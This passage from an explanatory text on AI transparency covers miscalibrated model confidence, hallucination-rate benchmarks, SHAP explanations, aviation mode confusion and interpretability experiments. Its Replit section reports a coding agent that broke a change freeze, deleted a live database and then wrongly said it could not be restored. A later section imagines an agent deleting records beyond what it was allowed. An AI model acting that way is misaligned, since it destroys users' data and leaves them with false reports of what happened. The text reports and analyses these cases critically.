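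*Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. As with the pneumonia models, guessing scores 0.5. The example's 11 right and 9 wrong answers make 99 pairs. The right answer is rated higher in 30 pairs, lower in 20 and the same in 49. Counting each tie as half gives a score of 0.55, so this person can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who rated every answer 55% would be perfectly calibrated, because 11 of the 20 answers are right, but would still score only 0.5 for discrimination.

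In the table, each cell gives the calibration error and then the discrimination score.

| Model | The model's own probabilities | People reading its usual explanations | People reading explanations worded to match its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

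Steyvers and colleagues call the differences between the first two columns of figures the *calibration gap* and the *discrimination gap*. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and people mostly erred by being too confident in those answers. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

The choice of questions may account for part of the calibration gap. The researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o mini was right 63% of the time in the experiment but 85% of the time on a larger sample. People whose confidence matched its normal accuracy would therefore have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about the same on both sets and whose answers people misjudged most. The discrimination gap is also large for all three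 models.

The length of explanations also misled people. The researchers had the models write long explanations, short ones, or a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

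Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why explanations sound more confident than the model's probabilities justify. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that a model writes its explanation after committing to an answer, so the most likely continuation is an argument for that answer. Both would also help explain why the reasons a model gives can differ from how it reached its answer.

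The last column of the table shows the results for more honest wording. The researchers had told the models to write as if they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever their actual confidence. They then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's probabilities. They chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the figures look better. But even when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, error was still lower (0.203) and discrimination better (0.649) for people reading GPT-3.5's matched explanations than for people reading its usual ones.

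On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers. Matched wording improved their judgments but did not make these answers more accurate, mostly because participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps mainly when a person can check it, such as by asking an expert or looking it up.

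### When current models guess

Those three models are old, and the gaps may be different for newer ones. Recent tests do show that leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets the model decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

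$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

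These figures can themselves create a false belief. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, because the formula leaves out every question the model got right. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together these numbers give roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
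|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |

Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Argon gets far fewer right but is almost never wrong. Excluding partly right answers, about one in five of Claude Opus 5.5's answers is wrong, compared with one in 25 of Argon's. A user who switches from Argon to Opus and trusts it just as much will therefore believe many more false things, unless the wrong answers look different. Settings matter too. Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort.

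Models probably make fewer errors on everyday questions, since the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing partly to most tests rewarding right answers without penalising wrong ones, so that a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that answers "I don't know". In November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to get a difficult question wrong than right. The four in the table now give more than three right answers for each wrong one, a large improvement.

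When a user asks a model how confident it is, its estimate is somewhat useful for ranking which answers to check first, but much less useful as a probability. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. After failing at earlier tasks, some models lowered their estimates and then made better decisions, but others didn't.

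### What else the system can do

Nobody can try a general-purpose model on every question, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this, using questions from 79 standard test tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

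For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. The researchers therefore used a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and later to predict people's beliefs about questions they had not rated. BERT predicted that people revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, people who see a model fail a simple question about colours tend to doubt it on chemistry, but a correct answer about colours does little to reassure them.

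This is a sensible way to judge a person. It failed in several cases with Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023. In each of these, people who saw the first answer became more confident about the second question, which the model got wrong:

| The model answered correctly | The model then got wrong |
|---|---|
| An economics question about income, spending and saving | ((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)), which is −3 |
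| Which position a football player ends up in after a series of swaps | Almost the same puzzle about another player |
| What Hume thought morality was based on | Whether stabbing someone or taking away a son's games is clearly wrong |

People usually learn arithmetic before economics, so a person's skill at economics is good evidence that they can do arithmetic. This inference is less reliable for a language model, which does not learn in that order. Textbook economics questions probably resemble much of its training text, while the exact numbers in an arithmetic problem may never have appeared there. Arithmetic that takes several steps is also harder for a model that answers without writing them out.

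When people infer a model's other abilities from the ones they have seen, a better model can be less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who works out the first model's limits will ask it only for arithmetic and never get a wrong answer. After seeing the second model do multivariable calculus, the same person may trust it with all three subjects. If they use it equally for each, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

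The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their performance. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. When wrong answers counted about 99 times as much, as they might for a very cautious user, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392. They conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. But they used BERT to predict people's expectations, and the scores came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. With so much weight on wrong answers, a model's score nearly equals people's average predicted doubt about the questions it gets wrong, so first and last place differ by only about one percentage point of doubt, which could well be chance. All eight models did badly, which is more important than their ranking. People's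 predicted confidence in the models averaged just over 60% on questions the models got wrong.

AI systems' abilities are still uneven. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's overall index but 14 points lower on one test of answering questions about software, because it was more likely to omit key facts. Someone who upgraded because of the overall score could reasonably expect it to answer those questions better too.

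People can also underestimate a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* borrows cognitive science's distinction between *competence*, an underlying ability, and *performance*, how that ability shows on one occasion. A model may fail a test of reasoning about other people's false beliefs because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to possible answers show the ability. The book contrasts anthropomorphism, reading human traits into a model too readily, with *anthropocentric bias*, which includes dismissing an ability because it does not look human. Since wrong answers affect people's expectations more than right ones, someone may abandon a model after a single silly mistake, even though it could have done the harder job they needed.

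Vafa and colleagues suggest that interfaces could help people see where a model performs well, but they did not test any. For now, the safest way for users to find out is to try the model on their own kind of work. A bank can test a model on 200 old applications with known outcomes, and will learn more from that than from an impressive answer to a question about economics.

### Feeling that one understands

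Explanations can also make people think they understand a system better than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people thought they understood devices such as crossbows, and natural events such as tides, until they had to explain them. They called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of AI produce this illusion.

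Participants played private lenders on a loan website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a risk of default predicted by a model of 100 decision trees. Coloured shading showed the SHAP credits, with red for facts that raised the risk and blue for facts that lowered it. For one applicant, having three or more dependents took seven percentage points off the average risk of 32%. Participants could also invent an applicant and see the model's prediction.

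The 107 people who took part online rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at five points:

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs in a test | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

The explanations raised people's ratings, but their test results then lowered those ratings to well below their starting level. People averaged 2.66 correct answers out of eight, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Another 40 people, who did the study with a researcher present, spent more than twice as long on the explanations and averaged 2.85. In that group, writing an explanation was enough to lower the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95, as Rozenblit and Keil would have predicted.

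People had learned something, since both groups did better than chance. But nobody took the test after seeing predictions alone, so we cannot tell from the study how much of that learning came from SHAP. The test was also hard, since most questions asked people to pick the right one of five risk ranges, and a bad result might lower anyone's rating of their own understanding. But the researchers had defined the middle of the rating scale as understanding the relative importance of each fact, and people who could answer a third of the questions correctly had still rated themselves above it.

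One likely cause is that SHAP doesn't show how facts combine, as with the mortgage and the high income. A lender who has learned from a few cases that "mortgages are bad" may be wrong about the next one. Chromik and colleagues cite a study in which even data scientists and machine learning engineers took such displays at face value and missed problems in the data and the model.

Finding out that their predictions were wrong helped these lenders, but more explanation might not have. A bank that wants to know whether its loan officers understand a score should ask them to predict it for a few new applicants and then show them the actual scores.

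## How opacity leads to mistakes in operating a system

A loan officer types "12" into a box marked "term", meaning 12 years, and the software treats it as 12 months. Monthly repayments on a 10,000-euro loan are then set at 833 euros before interest, instead of 69. The officer chose a reasonable term and the software calculated correctly. If the screen shows only "12", neither the officer nor the customer has any reason to suspect a problem until the first payment is due.

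An *operational misunderstanding* is a wrong action that someone takes because their understanding of the situation, the goal or the machine's state doesn't match the data and settings the machine is working from. This differs from overestimating a chatbot, which is a false belief about what it can do in general. A loan officer, for example, may know exactly what their software can do and be wrong only about what it is doing now.

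Aviation has the best evidence of such mistakes, because investigators can recover flight data and cockpit recordings after a crash. The systems in the cases below followed rules that engineers had written, so their opacity did not come from machine learning.

### Losing track of the mode

Many machines have *modes*, settings such as caps lock that change what the same action does. *Mode confusion* happens when someone acts as if a machine were in one mode while it is in another. In 1995, Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that advanced automation makes modes much harder to follow. A simple word processor changes mode only when its user presses something, but an autopilot can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches an altitude the pilots entered earlier.

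Even a deliberate action can have a hidden side effect. Sarter and Woods discuss an Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. Selecting a lower altitude could switch its autopilot to a mode that idled the engines, but only if the aircraft was close to its previous target altitude. They think the pilot did not realise the aircraft was within 200 feet of that target. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

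When a machine does something its operator did not expect, researchers call it an *automation surprise*. According to the researcher Earl Wiener, the questions pilots in highly automated cockpits ask most often are about the automation's current action, the reason for it, and its next step. They can get useful answers without studying the software if they know which mode is active, what target the system is pursuing, and what would make it change.

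Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots on a simulated flight with planned problems. When the pilots had to abandon a takeoff, 13 did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. Three others could explain this afterwards but had not acted on it in time. The remaining four responded entirely correctly, though one of them was following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. During the flight, some pilots entered a new target and waited for the aircraft to respond. A human co-pilot would have understood what they wanted, but the aircraft did not respond because they had not switched on a mode that would pursue the target.

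The researchers had designed the flight to expose gaps in pilots' knowledge, so these numbers do not measure how often such errors happen on ordinary flights. But they show that trained pilots can have gaps without knowing it. One comment afterwards was "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods blamed both the pilots' incomplete understanding and the displays' poor feedback. The two problems reinforce each other, because pilots who cannot see what the automation is doing cannot learn from it. The researchers' proposed remedies included reducing the number of modes and designing displays that show what the automation will do next.

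### 33 or 3.3

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter was descending towards Strasbourg in darkness and cloud when it hit a mountain about 10 nautical miles before the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes how the aircraft came to descend four times as fast as it should have.

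Pilots could set the autopilot's descent either as a speed in feet per minute or as an angle in degrees. A button switched between these modes, but both used the same knob and the same small window:

| Active mode | Number in the window | Resulting descent |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | 3.3 | 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute at approach speed |
| Vertical speed | 33 | 3,300 feet a minute |

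The captain had told the co-pilot that they would descend at 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of about 137 knots, or 13,900 feet a minute, that angle gives a descent rate of roughly 800 feet a minute (13,900 × tan 3.3°, or 13,900 × 0.058). The flight data show a steady descent of 3,300 feet a minute.

The Commission of Investigation could not establish the reason with certainty, but it considered two explanations "quite probable". The pilots may have believed the autopilot was in angle mode, because they had forgotten to change it or had pressed an identical button nearby. Or they may have known it was in vertical speed mode, and the captain dialled "33" from memory without thinking about the units. Both explanations involve confusing 33 with 3.3, but only the first is mode confusion. The commission thought an equipment fault very improbable but could not rule one out. *Airbus A320-111*, a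 later summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that investigators found a mistaken selection "highly probable", which is stronger than the commission's wording.

The descent lasted about a minute, and neither pilot corrected it. The number in the window was three times as large as the letters that identified the mode. The main flight display repeated the heading, speed and altitude the pilots had selected, but not the selected rate or angle of descent. It did show the actual vertical speed, which should have turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, so he had probably noticed the aircraft speeding up, but he did not look for the cause. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, because the controller's directions had left them to one side of the approach path.

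Pilots can't watch everything continuously, so they have to trust the autopilot between checks. The commission points out that too much trust lets errors through, while too little overloads the pilot. It concluded that the display suited normal flight but was poor at warning a crew that had already made a mistake. The display was accurate, but a pilot who expects to see 3.3 can look at 33 and feel reassured.

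The display was one of several problems. The pilots had just 162 and 61 hours of experience on the A320, they skipped required altitude checks, and the aircraft had no system to warn them of approaching ground. But crews in other countries had made such an error before. The Commission of Investigation found at least two very similar incidents, which neither the manufacturer nor the certification authorities had known about. According to the FAA, the display was changed after the crash to add two zeros in vertical speed mode, so that 33 became 3300. Pilots could benefit from this change without learning anything more about the autopilot.

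### A function missing from the manual

The Strasbourg pilots had learned about both modes, but when the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, its pilots did not know that one of its control functions existed. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. According to Good Morning America, Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's heavier, repositioned engines could tilt the nose too far up in certain circumstances.

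A Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that in both crashes, false data from a single sensor made MCAS repeatedly force the nose down. Lowering the nose would have been correct if the sensor had been right, but the pilots could tell that the aircraft was diving, so they tried to pull the nose back up.

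A congressional report that AirInsight quotes found that, hours after the FAA approved a redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked to remove references to it from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. AirInsight adds that Boeing had strong financial reasons to avoid extra pilot training. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing also rejected an indicator light for MCAS. This was the deliberate kind of opacity that Burrell describes, since a paragraph in the manual could have told pilots what the function did.

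In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes an early simulator trial in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. Pulling a control or flipping a switch is quick, but a pilot first has to work out what is wrong, and in both crashes several alarms were sounding at once.

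Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, but this did not prevent the second. Besides knowing that a function exists, pilots need to recognise what it is doing in time to respond.

### Tools that people stop noticing

More experience with a machine should prevent some of these errors, but it also brings transparency-in-use, which software designers often aim for. Wheeler argues in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* that such transparency is dangerous when the tool classifies things for its user.

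One of Wheeler's examples is a real supermarket trolley called the iCart. A display on its handle showed which of three health categories a product belonged to, and this changed how people shopped. Wheeler imagines a version that uses a neural network to choose the category and shows it as a colour. Shoppers would soon respond to the colours without thinking about the device. But neural networks sometimes classify things as no person would. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a network that could recognise pictures of cars failed to do so after changes too small for people to see. If the trolley made a mistake like this, the shopper would buy the wrong product and not notice. At worst, the shopper would end up with some unhealthy snacks, but Wheeler worries about the same thing happening where more is at stake. A loan officer who has used the same score for years could miss its mistakes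 in the same way.

Szegedy and colleagues altered their pictures to cause errors, so their results do not show how often a trolley would go wrong. But Wheeler's argument does not depend on strange errors, because someone who has stopped looking for mistakes can also miss ordinary ones.

Designers could make such tools more *intrusive*, so that people have to think about them. Wheeler grants that this helps with unfamiliar tasks. In an experiment with charting software, Reicherts and Rogers added a conversational assistant that interrupted beginners to guide their choice of chart. They concluded that such assistants suit new or open-ended problems. For familiar tasks, a tool that stays out of the way is usually better. Wheeler also expects demands for intrusive design to have little effect when neural networks often outperform human experts. Designers often can't display a network's reasons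 either, because nobody knows them.

Wheeler looks for a "sweet spot" between a tool that users don't notice and one that interrupts them. His model is the road sign. A driver on the way to Edinburgh Castle notices the sign, can compare it with what she knows about the city, and carries on driving. Kalnikaitė and colleagues tested something similar with a device that clipped onto shopping trolleys. Its lights showed how far a product had travelled, and a face showed how the shopper's choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said that it did not disturb them, although it slowed them down. They checked more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy. Wheeler takes the slower pace as evidence that they were thinking about what the device showed.

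Wheeler calls the idea speculative, and the experiment supports only part of it. People noticed the device, but few shoppers know how far a tin of tomatoes has travelled, so most could not have caught an error. The display window in the Strasbourg cockpit was also easy to see. For a sign to be useful in Wheeler's sense, the user needs something to compare it with, as when a pilot who sees a descent rate of 3300 feet per minute can compare it with the usual 800.

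### An agent that deleted a live database

An *AI agent* uses a language model to take a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted a live database of business executives' contact details, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

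Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. Analytics India Magazine reports that the agent's instruction file included the line "No more changes without explicit permission." The agent was also supposed to show him every proposed change before making it. SFist (2025) describes screenshots Lemkin posted in which the agent wrote that it had broken this rule and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment".

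The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing an empty database and had assumed its command would be safe. If that is accurate, Lemkin had in mind a database full of contacts that nobody was allowed to touch, while the agent was acting on information that there was no data to lose. But this is the agent's own explanation and, like Claude's account of carrying the one, it needs checking against other evidence.

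The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. He later wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the restore function had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either invented its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. A user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. The Stack reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore. The company's documentation or support staff would have been a better source than the agent that had just made the mistake.

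Lemkin had reason to expect that a freeze would stop all changes, as it would with a competent human programmer. But a written instruction is only part of a language model's input, and it makes some actions less likely without removing the agent's ability to perform them. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. He said Replit would also add a "planning-only" mode in which users could work with the agent without risking live code.

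This is a single case, known mainly from a customer's posts and the company's replies, so we can't infer from it how often agents do such things. But it shows that asking an agent what happened is a poor way to find out. The agent gave Lemkin a correct answer about what it had done, an uncertain one about why, and a wrong one about what he could do next.

### When the agent misreads the request

An autopilot follows its settings, whatever the pilot intended. If it is in vertical speed mode and the pilot dials 33, it descends at 3,300 feet a minute. Agents based on language models, by contrast, have to fill in what a request leaves out. This would have helped the pilots who entered a target and forgot to switch on a mode, but it also means an agent can do something nobody asked for.

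Suppose a bank employee asks an agent to "clear out the old loan applications", meaning to move closed cases to an archive. The agent instead deletes everything more than a year old, including cases under appeal, and reports that it has cleared 412 applications. The report is true and matches what the employee had in mind, so the employee has no reason to look further. An agent can also understand a request correctly but go beyond what its user allowed, for example by deleting the records to free up space after archiving them.

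More recently, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company for *So There's a Catch-22 Here*. All had built *multi-agent systems*, in which several agents share a task, and used them in their own work. One wanted to see at every moment what an agent was working on and what information it had, because "that's where some corruption could happen". An agent with wrong information can make a decision that would be reasonable if the information were right, so checking the decision alone may not reveal the fault.

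Errors are harder to trace when several agents work together, because one agent can pass an error to the next. At the bank, one agent might summarise the employee's request for another and leave out the rule about appeals. The second agent would then follow its instructions exactly and delete the wrong files. Someone who examined only the second agent would find nothing wrong with it.

Another participant wanted to know what information the agents had fetched and why, how and why they had chosen their tools, and how they had interacted. These questions are close to the pilots', but about the past. The same participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something unexpected happens, and wanted an audit log to reconstruct events. A log is enough if someone can still undo the damage, as at Replit, but it comes too late if data was deleted without a backup.

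The Strasbourg investigation suggests what such a log should contain. The recorders preserved the aircraft's rate of descent, but not the number in the window or the buttons the pilots pressed. This is one reason the Commission of Investigation could not decide between its two main explanations. A log of only an agent's commands would leave the same gap, so the log should also include the information the agent had at each step and what the user saw on the screen.

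An agent could instead ask for permission before every action. Sarter and Woods objected to a similar idea for cockpits because a machine that cannot infer its user's intentions would have to question almost everything, often at the wrong moment. People who get a hundred such requests a day may also start approving them without reading, which would be another case of transparency-in-use. Wheeler's middle ground suggests that agents should interrupt only for actions that are hard to undo, and should show what would change. A request such as "Delete 412 applications, 9 of them under appeal?" gives the bank employee specific details to check.

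The people Naik and colleagues interviewed disagreed about who should see how agents work. Some wanted full detail for developers and a simpler summary for users, and one thought it was too early to offer users any transparency. Others thought users most needed to know what a system cannot do, information that products rarely include. Because the study covered only 13 people from one company, it cannot show how common these views are. It also did not test whether any of the proposals prevents mistakes.

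The "catch-22" of the title comes from a participant who considered transparency crucial for long-term trust but said that customers first want proof that a system works. Companies may therefore put off transparency until customers depend on the system, by which time, if Wheeler is right, many will have stopped noticing the system.

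## What transparency asks of users, and what they do with it

A bank might show its loan officers every weight used to calculate a risk score, rather than the score alone. An officer who studies the weights may catch an error, or may find so much detail reassuring and approve the loan faster. Researchers can test which happens by giving two groups of people the same advice and showing only one group how the system produced it.

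### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments of this kind with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price for ordinary apartments. Some also saw the model's formula, which used either two of the facts or all eight. The two-fact formula added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom to a fixed amount.

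In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. A comparison group worked without a model.

People who saw the simple formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's outputs. Participants would have done better on average if they had copied the model's price. People who saw the eight-fact formula did worst at both guessing the model's predictions and estimating prices.

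The last two apartments had one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The model priced them too high because it valued bathrooms without considering the number of bedrooms. In the three-bathroom apartment, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price. People who could see the formula could have spotted this fault, but they corrected the price less than people who could not see it. For the two-bathroom apartment, people with a model made worse estimates than people without one, and those who saw a formula did worse than those who did not.

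A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth to match those in the rest of the United States, had much the same results. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the large errors about as well as anyone else. It also made no difference whether the researchers said the advice came from a model or a human expert, although people in Logg and colleagues' experiments had preferred algorithms.

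Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartments. People may also have *anchored* on their guess of the model's prediction, meaning that this guess pulled their own estimate towards it. Someone who understands a model well will guess that it will predict too high a price, and so will anchor on that price.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step. For half of them, a red message warned that the odd apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, among people who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula corrected the price less than those who didn't see it. With the message, both groups corrected more, and there was no significant difference between them.

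Such a warning is hard to provide in practice, because somebody has to know which cases are unusual and how. The researchers knew exactly what was wrong with their model. They suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, but this would not have caught the asthma rule, because a pneumonia patient with asthma is not unusual.

The formula did help the researchers, who read it, saw that it would overvalue bathrooms, and designed apartments to expose the problem. It was useful to people looking for a fault and with time to find one, but not to people pricing one apartment after another.

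### An aid that showed its calculations

A later experiment seems to show the opposite. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, each weighted by its importance to the mission. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could change the figures. An automated aid recommended one vehicle, and students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. After each mission, they learned whether they and the aid had been right.

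The aid was right 75% of the time, and students knew it was only "reasonably reliable". Each student completed 100 missions with low transparency, where the screen showed how heavily the aid weighted each factor. In another 100, the screen also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, the scores it had calculated, and the conditions it had included. The aid's mistakes all came from missing a condition or miscalculating its effect, so students could find them by comparing the display with the map. For example, if there was rain on the route but no rain symbol on the chart, the aid had left the rain out.

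| | Less transparency | More transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85–87% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The extra detail made students faster, more trusting and more willing to accept good advice. It hardly affected how often they rejected bad advice, even though the evidence against that advice was on the screen.

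Based on the rates that Tatasciore and colleagues report, students chose correctly in about 82.5% of missions with the less transparent aid and 86.5% with the more transparent one. In 20 earlier practice missions without the aid, they chose correctly about 83% of the time and took around 14 seconds per mission. The comparison is rough because practice came first, but it suggests that the less transparent aid saved time without improving decisions.

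In both studies, seeing more of the workings did not help people reject bad advice. The results for good advice differed, probably because of what people saw. The apartment formula was the same on every screen, and people had to apply it themselves. The vehicle display changed with each mission and showed what the aid had done in that case. The students also had much more practice, with feedback every time.

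### Telling advice apart and agreeing with it

People can accept more good advice because they have become better at recognising it, or because they have started to agree with everything. Psychologists separate these with two measures, *sensitivity* (d′) and *bias* (c):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

*H* is the share of good advice that a person accepts, and *F* is the share of bad advice they accept. The function *z* converts a share to a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes −0.25. Someone who accepts good and bad advice equally often has a *d′* of 0. A negative *c* means the person leans towards accepting advice.

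Suppose a loan officer reviews 200 recommendations to approve a loan, of which 150 are good and 50 are bad. The bank tries two new displays, with these invented results:

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | d′ | c | Good loans refused | Bad loans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 | 30 | 20 |
| Display A | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.51 | 15 | 20 |
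| Display B | 80% | 24% | 1.5 | −0.07 | 30 | 12 |

Both displays raise d′ by about the same amount. Display A does this by making the officer accept more good advice, which also increases the bias towards agreeing, while display B makes the officer reject more bad advice. Display A leads to fewer mistakes in total (35 against 42), but display B is better if approving a bad loan costs the bank more than about twice as much as refusing a good one, and for most lenders it costs far more than that.

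The students' results resemble display A. With more transparency, their average sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and their c moved from −0.25 to −0.39, a shift towards agreeing. Two earlier experiments from the same research group found a similar shift. In another, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, more transparency lowered people's sensitivity and made them worse at rejecting bad advice. So even if transparency makes people more accurate, that can be little reassurance where the most serious mistake is accepting bad advice.

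About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, unlike the confident wording that misleads people about chatbots' answers. Students used the labels, rejecting 74% of bad advice when the aid was somewhat confident but only 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted good advice less often when the aid was somewhat confident. These effects cancelled out, and students with the labels did no better overall than students without them.

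Confidence information did help pilots decide how to respond to ice on their aircraft in a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter. But the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it. When advice is right 60% of the time, people can't do well by accepting or rejecting all of it.

### Goals, reasons and projected outcomes

The vehicle displays followed a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. As Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, explains, it builds on a theory of how people keep track of a situation, which is that they notice what is around them, work out what it means and then project what will happen next. The model has three levels of information to help people do this with an automated system:

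| Level | What the display shows | Example from a lending system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | What the system is trying to do and what it proposes | Limit defaults; reject this application |
| 2. Reasons | Why it proposes this | Repayments would take 45% of income |
| 3. Projected outcomes | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain this is | 30% risk of default, based on few similar applicants |

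The levels match the pilots' questions about what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Chen and colleagues did not think every display needed all three levels. Someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

Bhaskara reviewed five early studies of such displays. In one, adding reasons to a basic plan raised acceptance of good advice by 11 percentage points, to 87%, and adding information about uncertainty raised it by only two more. In two of the five, further information made performance worse. In one of those two, the display added the age of a report, such as fog reported an hour ago, which apparently left people unsure how to interpret the advice.

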